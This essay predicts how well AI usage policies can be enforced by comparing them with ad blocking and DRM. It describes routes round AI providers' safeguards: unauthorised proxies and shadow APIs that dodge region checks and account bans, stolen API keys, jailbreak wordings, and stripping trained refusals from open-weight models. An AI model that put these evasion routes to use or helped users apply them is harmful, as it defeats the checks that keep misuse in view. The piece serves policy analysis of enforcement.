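# What the Ad-Blocking and DRM Arms Races Predict About Enforcing AI Usage Policies

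## What are AI usage policies, and where can a provider enforce them?

An AI usage policy is a company's set of rules for what people may use its AI model for, who may use it, and from which countries. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish one. A company can enforce part of its policy through technical safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking or closing accounts. Customers promise to follow the rest of the policy, but they may break that promise.

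How much of the policy the safeguards cover depends a good deal on how the user reaches the model. Many people never open the company's own app. They use another firm's product built on the model, buy access from a middleman, or download a different model and run it on their own hardware. Website owners, film studios and social networks have had a similar problem for decades, because some of their users run software that doesn't comply with their conditions. Their experience gives some basis for predicting how far AI companies will succeed in enforcing their policies.

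### What the policies forbid

Most of a usage policy concerns harmful uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, prohibits weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, the sexualisation of children, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar list, which the company revises as it finds new misuse. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the version in force since 12 November, reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this under several headings and has now gathered the rules under one.

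Other rules limit who may have access. Anthropic prohibits use of its products in some places, including China. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms headquartered in those places, wherever the company operates. Anthropic also forbids customers to resell or relay access to Claude without authorisation. OpenAI now requires prior approval from anyone who runs a platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not from developers who only use a model to power their application's features.

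Both companies restrict distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI's wording is more detailed, covering labels, scores and rankings as well as training text, and it applies to people who supply such material even if they never train a model. The stated reason is that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the rule plainly protects OpenAI's business too.

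Providers have five technical means of enforcing their usage policies, and a legal one. Trained refusals come from the model itself, which the company has trained to turn down certain requests. Filters are separate programs on the company's servers that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Account history lets the company connect a user's current request with earlier ones. Region and identity checks use the internet address, phone number, payment card or documents of whoever signs up. A client check tests whether the company made or approved the client, the program on the user's side that connects to the service. The legal means is the licence terms, which give the company grounds to close an account or, in principle, to sue. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, suspension and termination as its sanctions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* similarly describes automated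 detection, and loss of access for users who appear to be planning violence.

Some rules have no safeguard on any route. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain medical, legal and financial recommendations before they reach the person they concern. That review happens in a clinic or an office, so no filter on a server can establish whether it took place. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even where their makers' terms restricted it. They also noted that a phishing email, written to trick someone into giving up a password, can look identical to an innocent one.

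Permitted uses also vary by user. Security professionals can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. The right filter setting therefore depends on the customer, so the provider has to know who is asking.

### One forbidden request, five routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. He lives in a country the provider does not serve, and he is using a new account after the provider closed an earlier one. Under Anthropic's policy, he is violating the ban on malware, the regional limits and the ban on returning under a new account.

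If he uses the provider's own app, everything that matters happens on the provider's servers. He must first disguise his location and find a phone number or card that the provider does not link to him. Then his request has to get past the provider's filters and a model trained to refuse it. Some clever wordings get past both, but he has to find one while the provider is watching. Repeated attempts give the provider reason to close this account too. Anthropic says in its policy that a single block proves little, presumably because legitimate security researchers trip the same filters.

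A licensed wrapper is a third-party product, such as a coding assistant or a shop's customer-service bot, that passes its users' requests to someone else's model with the provider's permission. A wrapper that runs the model as an agent, sending it many requests automatically, is called a harness. The ransomware request reaches the same model and the same filters as before, but the account now belongs to the wrapper company. Unless that company passes on an identifier for each user, the provider cannot tell this man from the thousands of others behind the same account. The provider then has to rely on its contract with the company. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both the customer (here, the wrapper company) and the customer's users to follow the usage policy and the regional limits.

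A provider can sanction a wrapper by cutting off the whole product, which is a heavy and rather blunt penalty. Henderson and Lemley recount how OpenAI banned a developer's account after a political action committee used the company's model to create a "clone" of Dean Phillips, then a US presidential candidate, that could talk to voters. Until November 2022, OpenAI vetted wrappers in advance by requiring developers to register their applications. It then replaced registration with monitoring. Its new approval rule for intermediaries restores a little of that advance vetting for the customers whose users it has most trouble seeing.

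A proxy is a server that relays requests to a model under its own or other people's accounts, so that the provider does not see the real user. Some resellers have permission, and several cloud companies sell access to the big models openly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied the unauthorised kind, which they call shadow APIs. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs send requests to a model.) A shadow API sells access to a named model using the seller's own credentials, ignores regional limits and does not disclose where its access comes from. Switching to one takes little effort, and the researchers found users by searching for code that kept the model's name but replaced the provider's web address with the shadow service's.

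The proxy gets the man who wants ransomware past two of his three obstacles, the region check and his earlier ban. The region check applies to the proxy's server, which can be in a permitted country, and the ban doesn't cover the proxy's account. His requests are also mixed with other people's, which makes them harder to pick out. The filters and refusals still apply if the proxy sends his request to the model it advertises, but it may not. Of the 24 shadow endpoints that Zhang and colleagues examined, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. A proxy that runs on cheap consumer subscriptions may also have to imitate the official client, which a client check can detect. Anthropic tightened such checks in January 2026, according to the unsigned web page *Anthropic TOS changes 2025*.

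He might instead steal an API key, the long password by which a program identifies the paying account. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement forbids business customers even to sell or transfer their keys. A stolen key gives the thief the victim's clean record and verified identity. If the victim had permission for looser cyber safeguards, the thief presumably gets those too, which would make this route worse for the provider than a proxy for as long as the key works. That may not be long, because the victim is billed for the thief's use. Once the victim or the provider notices, either can cancel the key.

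The last route avoids the provider's servers. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output, and an open-weight model is one whose creator lets the public download them. The man runs such a model on his own computer behind a local frontend, the interface through which he uses it. No request leaves his computer, so there is no account, region check or server-side filter. The downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can change them, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning three percent of a model's weights was enough to remove its refusals. The creator can watch for misuse and go to court, but as of 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no creator who had sued over terms of this kind. The man can't run Claude this way because Anthropic does not release its weights, so he is limited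 to what the best downloadable model can do.

| Safeguard | Provider's own app | Licensed wrapper | Proxy or unauthorised reseller | Stolen key | Open-weight model, local frontend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Act | Act | Act, if the proxy serves the model it names | Act | Present at download; the user can remove them |
| Provider's filters | Act | Act | Act, on the same condition | Act, at the victim's settings | Absent |
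| Account history | The user's own | The wrapper company's, unless it identifies its users | The proxy's, with many users mixed together | The victim's | Absent |
| Region and identity checks | Apply to the user | Apply to the wrapper company, which must screen its users | Apply to the proxy operator | Mostly satisfied by the victim's details | Absent |
| Client checks | Act | Little use: the wrapper has permission | Act where the proxy imitates an official client | Little use: a key works with almost any program | Absent |
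| Licence terms | Bind the user | Bind the company and, through it, its users | The operator is in breach; the user is often unknown | The thief is unknown | Exist on paper; the creator must find the user and sue |

Providers can enforce rules about content on four of the five routes, because refusals and filters work on the text of a request regardless of who sent it. Rules about who may use a model and where fail when requests pass through a proxy. The ban on distillation is hard to enforce because a single question and answer look harmless, and only the volume and pattern of requests reveal the purpose. A provider can find that pattern far more easily in one account's history than in traffic spread over hundreds of accounts.

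### Ad blockers, copy protection and unofficial clients

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that stops a web page from loading or showing ads. Publishers offer articles and videos for free on the understanding that people will see the ads, but an ad blocker lets people read or watch without them. This is possible because the page has to be sent to the reader's computer, where the reader's own software controls what appears on the screen.

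Digital rights management (DRM) means technical locks that limit what a buyer can do with a digital work, for example by letting a film play only on approved devices. The supplier encrypts the film, but the device has to decrypt it to play it, so the buyer has both the locked file and the means of unlocking it. Getting round the lock without permission is called circumvention, and in the United States it can be unlawful in itself.

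Unofficial clients are programs that connect to an online service without its owner's approval. For example, NewPipe plays YouTube videos on Android phones without ads. The owner of such a service keeps the data on its own servers and can refuse requests, so it is in a stronger position than a film studio. An AI company dealing with a proxy is in much the same position.

Ad blocking and digital rights management (DRM) are fair comparisons for AI usage policies because in both, a supplier sets conditions on use and some users run software that ignores them. The comparisons are imperfect, because a film must reach the buyer's device to be watched, while a hosted model stays on the provider's servers and the user receives only its answers. An open-weight model is closer to a film sold without a lock. Ads and DRM also mostly protect income, while a usage policy combines commercial rules, such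 as a ban on resale, with rules against serious harm. The history of ad blocking and DRM is probably a better guide to enforcing the commercial rules.

### Four questions for predicting a contest

The outcome of a contest between a supplier and its users turns largely on the answers to four questions.

1. Who controls the machine where the check runs? A user can inspect, change or delete a check on his own computer. When the check runs on the supplier's server, he can only vary what he sends and look at what comes back.

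2. Does one break serve everyone? Stripping the lock from a film takes skill, but watching the resulting copy takes none, so one able person is enough for millions of viewers. The same goes for a downloadable model once somebody has removed its refusals and posted the result. A stolen key serves only the people who can share it before the owner cancels it. A jailbreak, which is a wording that gets a hosted model past its refusals, may spread through a forum in an afternoon and stop working a week later.

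3. Can the supplier repair it for everyone at once? A provider that changes a filter on its servers changes it for every user from the next request on. Nobody can call back a file that thousands of people have saved.

4. How much leakage defeats the purpose? A newspaper can lose a fifth of its ad views and stay in business. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats can likewise survive a fair number of violations. Its ban on designing biological weapons may not survive one, so a filter with a given failure rate can be good enough for one line of a usage policy and nowhere near good enough for another.

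## Who won the ad-blocking contest, and why?

Ad blockers won on ordinary web pages. Anyone who installs a good one on a desktop computer can read most news sites without ads, and publishers have found no lasting way to prevent it. Facebook and YouTube have done better because each controls both the content and the ads and can mix the two on its own servers. Google and Apple have a different kind of power over blockers because they make browsers and phones that the blockers have to run on.

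### How a blocker recognises an ad

On most news sites, the reader's browser follows instructions in the page to fetch ads from other companies' servers. A blocker compares each of these requests with a filter list of known ad locations and cancels any that match. Other rules on the list describe parts of a page, such as a box the publisher has labelled "Ad3Right", and the blocker hides those parts.

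A publisher can defeat a rule by moving the ad to a new address or renaming the box that holds it, so the lists need constant repair. Volunteers do this work for EasyList, the best-known list. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, counted about 8,000 rounds of edits to EasyList in 2015, which added some 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000. But a volunteer has to write each rule only once, because every subscriber's blocker then downloads it automatically.

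### Three small contests

Storey and colleagues disagreed with most people who wrote about ad blocking in the 2010s, who expected either that the two sides would keep outwitting each other indefinitely or that the publishers would come out ahead. They described four states that a reader and a website can be in: the reader sees the ads, the blocker hides them, the site has detected the blocker, or the blocker has disabled the site's detection code as well as the ads. Each side has three moves that change the state, and the six moves pair off into three small contests.

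| Contest | Publisher's move | Blocker's move |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding ads | Disguise the ads so that the blocker misses them | Learn to recognise them again |
| Detecting blockers | Test whether the ads appeared, then nag the reader or withhold the article | Conceal the blocker from the test |
| Disabling the detectors | Disguise the detection code | Find the detection code and switch it off |

The escalation stops there because of privilege, meaning how much one program may read and change of another. A browser extension can rewrite a web page's code, but that code can't read or change the extension. Suppose a publisher plants a fake ad as bait and runs a script to check whether it is visible. The extension can intercept the script's query and return a false answer. Storey and colleagues borrowed this trick from rootkits, malicious programs that hide by falsifying what the operating system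 reports. The publisher can then only disguise the script and hope the extension overlooks it.

They built such an extension and tried it on 50 sites that tested for ad blockers, and none detected it. They also managed to disable the detection code on all 50, but this took much more work because the sites used 40 different methods between them. They concluded that concealment was more likely to work in the long term.

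The argument assumes that the user fully controls the browser. Storey and colleagues recognised that a browser maker with advertising income might not be friendly to blockers, and that phones were often locked down. But they expected at least some browsers to support blockers for as long as users wanted them.

It also covers only code that runs on the reader's machine. A publisher can see from its server records that a browser never requested the ads, and an extension can't falsify those records. To stay hidden, a blocker therefore has to download the ads and cover them up, which loses the faster loading and tracking protection that many people install a blocker for.

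Perhaps for that reason, the popular blockers have mostly taken the laborious route. *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how these blockers replace a site's script with a harmless copy that contains the functions the site expects to find. They also inject small scripts of their own. uBlock Origin, one of the most widely used blockers, has some that disguise its presence on the streaming sites of CBS and Paramount. Storey and colleagues were right about which side would have the advantage in these two contests, but that advantage still depends on volunteers writing rules by hand, which the researchers had hoped to reduce.

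### Recognising ads by sight

Privilege helps the blocker less in the contest over hiding ads, because a blocker that can access everything on the page still has to work out which parts are ads.

Facebook exploited this in August 2016 by making the code around an ad look the same as the code around a friend's post. Adblock Plus, another popular blocker, had new rules within days. Facebook changed its code again, and when Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017, Adblock Plus still couldn't remove ads from the news feed. By their account, the change contributed to a 22 percent rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about a billion dollars a year. A newspaper that rents space to ad networks can't easily do the same, because its ads come from addresses that blockers can add to a filter list.

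The researchers responded with a prototype that ignored a page's code and examined what a person would see. US and European law requires ads to be recognisable, so the program could search for the word "Sponsored" or for AdChoices, a small icon that the industry puts on many ads. In tests, it identified all 50 Facebook ads and 208 of 212 news-site ads with the icon. To fool it, a publisher would have to make the labels harder for people to read too, which would annoy readers and might break the law. But the method relied on labels, and 37 of 173 ads sampled from news sites had none.

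Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, then fooled the program without bothering the reader by using adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier misread them. They attacked seven visual detectors, including imitations of a system that Adblock Plus was developing, with success rates of 100 percent against all seven. A single pattern laid over the ads worked on nearly every combination of website and ad. They also showed that one Facebook user could post an altered picture that made the blocker hide somebody else's post.

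Tramèr and colleagues thought the problem was inherent in the approach. A publisher can download the blocker, study its classifier at leisure and prepare ads that defeat it, while the blocker has to judge each page almost instantly. A blocker gets its privilege from running on the user's machine, but running there also exposes its methods to its opponents.

Recognizing ads by their appearance has not replaced filter lists. When the privacy company DuckDuckGo added YouTube ad blocking to its browser in July 2026, it relied on uBlock Origin's lists, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026).

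### When the browser's maker also sells ads

Google sells ads and makes Chrome, so Chrome is the obvious place to test the assumption that users control their browsers. In 2018 Google announced Manifest V3, which changed what Chrome extensions may do. Under Manifest V2, a blocker could inspect each network request as it was made and decide whether to cancel it. Under V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome does the matching. Chrome allots each extension 30,000 rules and caps the total for all extensions in a browser at 330,000. It can also suspend an extension's background code when it is idle.

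Google said it made the change for privacy, security and speed, and it had some grounds for concern, since malicious extensions had used their access to steal data. Ad-blocker developers objected that fixed rules would adapt poorly to new ads, and that ads might appear briefly while an extension was starting up. Google went ahead anyway, telling developers that it planned to finish removing the old type of extension by June 2025.

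*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of blocking between the old and new versions of four popular blockers. The study had automated Chrome browsers visit 114 ad-supported websites ten times. The old versions blocked an average of 2.89 ads and 24.87 trackers per site, and the new ones blocked 2.85 and 26.49. The results held on two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites. One visible difference was cosmetic. In 100 side-by-side comparisons, the new version alone left an empty placeholder in 14 cases, and the old version alone did so in two.

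The experiment was an easy test in some respects. Lukic and Papadopoulos left out sites that tried to stop ad blockers, visited only home pages and didn't test video ads. They also didn't measure how quickly a blocker recovers after a publisher changes its code, which is where fixed rules seem most likely to hurt. By then, Google had also softened V3, allowing more rules after consulting the blocker makers. For ordinary ads on ordinary sites, though, I think these numbers make the collapse that many users feared unlikely.

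Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, is less satisfied. The review site Adblock Tester reports in *YouTube Ad Blockers That Still Work in 2026* that he says uBlock Origin works best on Firefox, and the site attributes the difference to Manifest V3. For Chrome, he now offers uBlock Origin Lite, a separate blocker that works within the new rules. His view is compatible with the measurements, because a blocker can lose flexibility that matters on difficult sites and still do as well as before on the average home page.

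Ukani and colleagues, two of whom work for the browser maker Brave, found gaps that had little to do with Manifest V3. They studied local frames, which a page creates empty inside itself and then fills with content. A local frame has no web address, and blockers often failed to work out which site it belonged to. They found 19 flaws in six popular tools. On 14.3 percent of the 21,965 sites they visited, local frames made requests that the filter lists would block. That figure overstates the leakage, because only Brave's iPhone app let such requests through in their tests. The other flaws mostly left ads visible that the blocker should have hidden, or kept its protective scripts out of the frame. The researchers couldn't tell whether any site was deliberately using local frames to evade blockers.

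Four of the six makers had fixed their tools by the time the study came out, AdGuard within seven weeks and Apple after seven months. Hill fixed one flaw in uBlock Origin Lite immediately but left another unfixed because he thought a fix would slow the browser too much.

The flaw in Brave's iPhone app shows how a platform owner can weaken an ad blocker without banning it. Apple limits each blocking extension to 150,000 rules, and in August 2024 EasyList and its companion tracker list already had 123,931 combined. Brave wrote a second blocking mechanism to get around the limit, and that mechanism contained the flaw.

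Platform owners can also act against advertisers. In October 2026, IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for the ad industry, complained that Apple can block advertising companies in Safari remotely and without appeal (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab says Apple can block ad vendors remotely*). It advised publishers to move some advertising functions from the reader's device to servers at the edge of the network. Users have some recourse against a browser maker because they can switch browsers. Firefox has said it will keep supporting both types of extension.

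### Ads inside the video

YouTube has traditionally delivered each ad as a separate video. The player requests the ad, plays it and then starts the video the viewer chose. A blocker can cancel the request or remove the instruction to play the ad, so the chosen video starts at once.

With server-side ad insertion, YouTube joins the ad to the video before sending either. The browser receives a single stream, so a blocker that cancels the request loses the video too. AdGuard, which makes a leading blocker, admitted in *New YouTube ad strategy* that it had no ready solution but was optimistic about finding one. The inserted ad also delays everything after it, which disrupts tools that skip parts of a video by timestamp.

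The player needs signals that an ad is running to show a label or a skip button, and blockers can still detect those signals. A blocker might then skip the ad, or mute the sound and cover the picture. But YouTube could hold back the rest of the video until the ad's running time has passed. The viewer would then still have to wait, because a blocker can't make the server send data early, whatever privileges it has on the viewer's computer.

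YouTube doesn't seem to have used this advantage fully. In July 2026, DuckDuckGo's browser was blocking ads before and during YouTube videos, and Adblock Tester still rates uBlock Origin among the most effective YouTube blockers on browsers that can run it. Neither would be likely if YouTube inserted every ad on the server.

YouTube also tries to detect blockers. The Swedish site Adblock (2026) reported on 20 November that YouTube warns on its help page that blocking ads breaks its terms and that it may stop videos from playing for people who do so. Its detection has worked inconsistently. After one earlier update, Windows Central reported that videos had stopped playing for some people with blockers, but its own writer had no trouble using uBlock Origin on Microsoft Edge.

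YouTube can profit from this contest without winning it outright, because viewers who tire of broken videos may start watching ads or pay for a subscription. TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers* describes users who still find ways around the ads. The number of those 150 million who subscribed because their ad blocker failed is unknown.

### How many people block ads?

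Estimates of how many people use ad blockers vary widely. Lukic and Papadopoulos cite 31.5 percent of internet users worldwide, a figure from the marketing website Backlinko. Firefox's own usage data are more reliable but much narrower. Ukani and colleagues report that 8.49 percent of desktop Firefox users had uBlock Origin in December 2024, which leaves out other blockers, phones, and browsers with built-in blocking.

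The eight extensions that Lukic and Papadopoulos tested had more than 133 million Chrome users in August 2024, according to Google's extension store, but that total probably counts many people twice. Two versions of Adblock Plus accounted for 85 million of it, and five months later the store showed about 41 million users for Adblock Plus. Estimates from 2015 and 2016 were also inconsistent, ranging from 11 percent of users worldwide to 26 percent of devices in 11 countries.

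Publishers lost the technical contest over ordinary pages, but even on the highest of these figures, most people still see ads because they never installed a blocker. Online advertising was worth more than $200 billion when Tramèr and colleagues wrote.

### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

Publishers couldn't defeat ad blockers in the browser, and Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, has spent years fighting Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, in court. A claim under competition law finally failed in 2018, according to heise online's *Copyright*, and Springer turned to copyright.

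Springer argues that the code of its websites is a computer program and that Adblock Plus creates an unauthorised altered version of it. To display a page, a browser stores the file that the publisher sends, builds temporary structures from it, and uses them to work out what to draw. Adblock Plus changes these structures but not the file. Two Hamburg courts rejected Springer's claim, in 2022 and 2023. The higher court reasoned that the blocker affected only how the program ran, not the program itself.

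In *Werbeblocker IV* (31 July 2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside part of that decision and found the Hamburg court's reasoning unclear and partly contradictory. The Hamburg court had held that the blocker only influenced how the program ran, but had also accepted that it overwrote some of Springer's commands and changed code. It had not addressed Springer's point about bytecode, an intermediate form of a program that a browser translates into instructions for the processor. If that bytecode, or the code generated from it, counts as part of a protected program, a blocker that alters it might infringe copyright.

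Springer still has a difficult case. On the same day, the court ruled against Sony in a dispute with the maker of cheating software for Sony's games. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* explains that Sony lost because copyright in a program doesn't cover the values the program stores in memory while it runs. Springer has to persuade the Hamburg court that Adblock Plus changes code rather than those kinds of values. The court may then have to consider whether Springer owns the relevant rights, whether it consented to the changes, whether a legal exception applies and whether Eyeo is responsible for what its users do. The case appears to be still pending.

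A victory for Springer would probably hurt Eyeo more than ad blocking itself. A court can order a German company to stop distributing its product, but volunteers around the world could keep maintaining filter lists. Storey and colleagues examined American law in 2017 and thought most claims against blocker makers would fail. Even the ban on circumventing technical locks would not help a publisher that merely covered an article with a pop-up. They also thought suing individual users was hopeless, noting that the music industry had tried it and given up.

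### The prediction for AI

If enforcement of AI usage policies follows the same course, checks that run on the user's machine will lose to software with more privileges there. If a provider's app adds a warning beneath an answer, another program can remove it. If the app identifies itself to the server by sending data in a particular pattern, an unofficial client can copy that pattern. The provider can keep changing the pattern, as Facebook kept changing its code, and this may be worth doing if it makes imitation hard enough.

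Checks on the provider's server can last because users can't remove them and still get the answer, much as viewers can't block an inserted ad without losing the video. The AI provider is in a stronger position than YouTube because it can withhold the answer, while YouTube has to send the video. Users also can't download the provider's filter and study it, as publishers can with an ad blocker.

A check can also last if it runs in a layer the provider owns, such as a browser or an operating system. Google owns both, but most AI companies depend on somebody else's and would need the owner's help. One form of help is attestation, in which the device provides cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. Chrome's history suggests that even an owner should expect limited results while its users can easily leave. Google rewrote Chrome's rules for extensions, but the blockers that adapted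 still remove about as many ordinary ads as before.

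## How long do digital locks last, and what is the delay worth?

Digital locks on films and games have lasted from an hour to more than a year. People have broken nearly all the locks that protected something popular, but a lock that fails late enough can still be worth its cost. A big PC game makes most of its money around its release, so its publisher mainly needs the lock to hold for the first few weeks. Denuvo, the best-known lock for PC games, usually held that long between 2020 and 2025 but often hasn't in 2026.

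### Why DRM is hard in principle

Encryption protects a message well when the sender and the recipient both want to keep somebody else out. A spy who intercepts the message doesn't have the key, and with a good cipher he will never guess it. With DRM, the customer is both the recipient and the spy, and his own player has to contain the key to the film. The studio can hide the key in a chip or scatter it through a program, but the customer can search for it in private for months.

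Someone copying a film may not even need the key, because the film has to leave the player as pictures and sound, which he can record. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers pointed out that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy and share programmes from a cable or satellite subscription.

The engineers thought software was easier to protect, because recording a game only produces a video of somebody playing it. To copy the game itself, a cracker has to find and disable the code that checks for a licence. The game's maker has to make that code hard to alter, but doesn't have to keep a decryption key hidden. Even so, the engineers observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system released up to then.

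### Why one unlocked copy is enough

Most customers have neither the skill nor the patience to break a lock. Biddle and colleagues explained why this doesn't help the studio much. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
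2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three hold, a lock that defeats nearly every buyer has failed almost as completely as one that defeats nobody.

The engineers also noted that some locks are vulnerable to what they called "break once, break everywhere", where the method that opens one person's player opens everyone else's too. A better design requires a fresh attack on each player, but its benefit is limited because a single opened player is enough to release an unlocked copy of everything it can play.

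The engineers thought DRM could still be useful, depending on how fast copies spread as well as how long the lock took to break. Even a poor lock would work well if people could share files only within small, isolated groups of friends, because each group would need its own expert to break it. An excellent lock would be worthless if everyone could get any file instantly, and real networks were somewhere in between. In 2002 many people still used dial-up modems, and the engineers thought only determined or very thrifty users would download films when a rental cost a few dollars. Faster connections have since removed most of that protection.

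Some companies hoped to control the player instead, by hiding a mark in each film and requiring every device to refuse marked copies that came without a licence. Biddle and colleagues expected this to fail too. Customers would prefer devices that played everything. The devices would probably all have to contain the same secret key, which somebody would extract and publish, and nobody could replace the hardware in millions of homes each time a key was published.

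A lock also makes the legal product worse than the pirated one, because only the buyer faces its restrictions. The engineers therefore thought a shop would probably make more money selling unprotected songs, and the music industry did eventually drop DRM from downloads.

The argument's weak point is timing. Its first assumption is that a copyable version will get out, with no estimate of when. For a seller, whether that takes a day or a year may determine most of the profit.

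### A lock that nobody could repair, and one that somebody could

In 1999 programmers permanently broke the Content Scramble System (CSS), the lock on DVDs. Each company that made DVD players received a secret key to build into them. Every disc carried about 400 copies of the key to its film, each encrypted with a different player key, so any licensed player could unlock one. The programmers extracted a player key from software where it was poorly hidden, and released a program called DeCSS that unlocked DVDs.

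In theory, the industry could have left that player's key off future discs. But the cipher was so weak that, once people knew how it worked, they could recover the other keys on an ordinary computer. A stronger cipher would have made new discs unplayable on existing players. Biddle and colleagues noted that DeCSS spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. US law banned supplying such tools, and the studios sued over it, but itspread anyway.

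The DVD was still a huge commercial success. Most people kept buying and renting discs, just as most people still see ads, and for some years films were too large to download easily.

Blu-ray's designers planned for break-ins to its copy protection, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Each player has its own set of keys, although all copies of a software player may share one. Each disc contains a block of data from which any player that hasn't been revoked can calculate the key to the film. If crackers publish a player's keys, the licensing body can issue a new block for future discs that is useless to that player. To play those discs, owners of the affected software have to install an update with new keys.

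Revocation worked as designed in 2007 but didn't achieve much. Crackers took keys from software players, the licensing body revoked them, and crackers found a replacement before discs with the new block reached the shops. Revocation also can't change discs already sold or recall a film that somebody has copied. AACS therefore gave the industry a chance to restore protection for future releases, which CSS had not, but films already released remained unprotected.

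Satellite broadcasters can repair a broken lock much faster because they transmit continuously. Biddle and colleagues described systems that changed the key every few seconds, so pirates who wanted live television needed a constant supply of new keys. They could still record a programme and share it afterwards.

### Denuvo from 2014 to 2025

The Austrian company Denuvo, owned by the security firm Irdeto, makes software of the same name that ties a game to the buyer's computer and keeps checking that computer while the game runs. The software also moves parts of the game's code into a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the program, which makes the code very hard to follow. Cracking a game the traditional way means finding the checks and patching them without breaking anything else, then repeating much of that work for the next game.

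Denuvo has alternated between periods when it was almost never cracked and periods when its protection collapsed. Most of the dates below come from Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. The 2017 figures come from Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back* (2017) and Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017).

| Period | What changed | How long games held out |
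|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Denuvo launches | About a month |
| From about 2016 | Denuvo releases an upgraded version | About a year and a half, by one account |
| February to April 2017 | Denuvo releases another version | Nearly two months and counting |
| October 2017 | Crackers catch up | Less than a day |
| 2018 | Denuvo adds VMProtect, a further layer of scrambled code | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Crackers break that version fully | Short again |
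| 2020 to 2025 | Further updates; only two known crackers remain active | Most games stay uncracked, and the rest fall well after release |

Lasting a month without being cracked was already unusual in 2014, when crackers could often defeat older kinds of protection in an afternoon. In 2017 Techdirt predicted that Denuvo's new version would fail too, because all DRM does "on a long enough timeline", and it was cracked within months. But Denuvo held up better after 2020 than that prediction suggests. Only two people, known as Empress and voices38, could still produce unlocked copies, and they couldn't keep up with the number of new games.

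Denuvo also creates problems for paying customers. It limits how many computers a buyer may activate a game on, and it needs to contact a server from time to time, so a game may stop working for good if the servers close. Many players also say it makes games stutter, which Denuvo denies. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) reports that research has supported both sides, depending on who did it.

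### The bypasses of 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a different method and demonstrated it on the game *Persona 5 Royal*. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls what information the operating system gets about the machine. Companies routinely use hypervisors to run several virtual computers on one physical one. MKDev's version intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false answers, so the checks pass.

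The method has the same advantage of privilege over Denuvo that browser extensions have over web pages, because Denuvo runs as an ordinary program and can't easily inspect a layer below Windows. It leaves the game almost untouched, so it is called a bypass rather than a true crack. Denuvo had forced crackers to start nearly from scratch on each game, but a bypass carries over from one game to the next far more easily than a crack does.

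Pirates had a bypassed copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* about an hour after its release and one of *Crimson Desert* on its first day. They broke the protection on *Pragmata* two days before it went on sale, as PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported in April. By then, the only Denuvo games that a Reddit forum tracking cracks still listed as neither cracked nor bypassed were virtual-reality titles.

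People who use a bypass take a security risk. They have to switch off some of Windows's protections against malicious software, then install a hypervisor that has access to everything on the computer and was written by semi-anonymous strangers. This could go wrong even if the strangers are honest. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) reports that an administrator of the forum where much of the work takes place warned that a bug in the hypervisor could give an attacker complete and undetectable control. The bypasses also ran badly on many computers with Intel processors.

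FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easy download, at first refused to use the bypasses for this reason. She changed her mind after the developers dropped some of the riskier requirements, and she labels the games that use one. As of the end of March, TorrentFreak knew of no major incident linked to the bypasses.

### Have Irdeto's countermeasures worked?

In March 2026 Irdeto promised updated versions of Denuvo for the affected games and said the updates wouldn't slow the games down or run any deeper in the computer than before. Kirigiri, one of the bypass developers, replied that Denuvo would then never be able to detect the bypass properly. That may be too confident, because a program can sometimes infer that a hypervisor is present from how long certain operations take.

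At the end of April, the publisher 2K reportedly added another countermeasure to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, a check that makes each copy contact Denuvo's servers every 14 days. Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* reported that the bypass couldn't defeat this check, because the response has to come from the real server. A traditional crack could still defeat it in principle by removing the code that requests the response. The check may also prevent the game from starting for someone who paid for it and takes it travelling on a handheld computer.

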